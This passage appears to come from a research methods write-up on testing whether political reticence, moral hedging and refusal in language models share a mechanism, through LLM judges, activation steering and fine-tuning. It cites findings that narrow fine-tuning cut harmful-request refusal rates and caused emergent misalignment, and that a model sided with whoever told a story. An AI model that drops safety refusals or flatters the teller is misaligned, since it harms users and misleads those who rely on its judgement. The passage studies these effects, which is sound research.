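When an answer scores 1, the judge also records its form: a refusal, a survey of both sides, an expression of doubt or a change of subject. The figures for political and moral questions in the first table come from the scores, and the second table comes from the forms. Most of the hedged answers that Javed and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which affirmed a right but mentioned an opposing view, would score 3.

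People would have to check the automatic judge on a sample of answers. Goldfarb and colleagues' two experts agreed fairly well on neutrality (0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and their automatic judge matched the experts' consensus with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. The experts agreed less on which of three ways an answer leaned. Their score of 0.65 was just below the 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues treat as the minimum, so a four-point scale may need several rounds of revision. The automatic judges in the steering studies did worse. Luo and colleagues' judge failed its check against human raters, and Ong and colleagues' judge ranked answers enough like a human did on only 4 of the 15 behaviours they checked.

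Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that models refuse far less often when a question comes with options to choose from, so answers should be open-ended. A forced choice also prevents the model from surveying both sides. It is still useful as a second measure, since it can show whether steering changed which side the model favours or only its willingness to state one.

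### Training on political reticence alone

Fine-tuning can show whether training one behaviour changes the others, while steering shows the effect of changing activations along an existing direction. The experimenter trains one copy of a model only on balanced answers to partisan questions, and measures moral hedging and refusals before and after. The starting model has to take sides on politics, or it will have little to learn.

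The copy of the model trained on political reticence must be compared with a second copy trained on something neutral, such as plain factual answers of the same length about politics. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and lowered Qwen's by 31 when it answered without reasoning first. In a hypothetical case where refusals fell by 20 points after training on political reticence and by 19 after neutral training, the reticence would account for only one point of the drop.

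One way to see whether the hedging direction is involved is to measure how far the activations on moral questions move along the original direction m. Another is to extract m again after training and compute its cosine with the original, using the original's self-agreement as the upper limit. If activations move along m and hedging rises, the two behaviours are probably linked through that direction. If hedging rises without movement along m, either the model hedges by another route or m was a poor estimate. If neither changes, political reticence probably doesn't depend on a general trait, at least for this kind of training.

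The effects of narrow training can spread beyond the training data. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a model that mostly complied with harmful requests and was then fine-tuned on one category of harm, following a rule-based ethical code. Its harmful answers in a category left out of the training data fell from 90.7% to 15.2%. But this transfer was between two kinds of harm, and going from politics to moral hedging is a larger step.

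*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training in the opposite direction, using a model's own ratings to reward moral arguments. The share of hedged advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous moral choices changed the verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But the model sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). So training can make a model more committed without improving its judgement, which is a good reason to score the two separately. A useful counterpart to training on political reticence would be to test whether a model trained this way also becomes readier to state political views or comply with harmful requests.

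Fine-tuning can also blur a model's moral distinctions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that after training on insecure code, most of the models it tested gave different moral concerns more similar ratings, mainly because their lower ratings rose towards the top of the scale. A model that treats every consideration as important might well hedge more. The settled moral questions would help detect this, because hedging should rise on those questions too.

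### What small open models can show

Researchers need a model's weights to run these experiments, which rules out the leading commercial assistants. The most comparable experiments used models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, which may not refuse, withhold opinions or hedge in the same way as the assistants most people use. If a small model rarely hedges on moral questions, researchers will have few hedged answers from which to compute a direction. García-Ferrero and colleagues also found that removing political refusals with the same method weakened harm refusals much more in two 4B models than in an 80B one, so a small model might appear to have a shared mechanism where a larger one doesn't.

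*What Can We Actually Steer?* cites work that found larger models are not necessarily more steerable, and that models are often easier to steer in one direction than the other. Differences between model families could matter as much as size. In Ong and colleagues' results, about a third of the pairs had side effects in Gemma 3 4B and about half in the other two models, and the relationships between the safety-related behaviours and the rest were quite different in Gemma and Qwen. The experiment should cover at least three families, with two sizes in each. If the matrices differed between models, the three behaviours would share a mechanism in some models and not in others.
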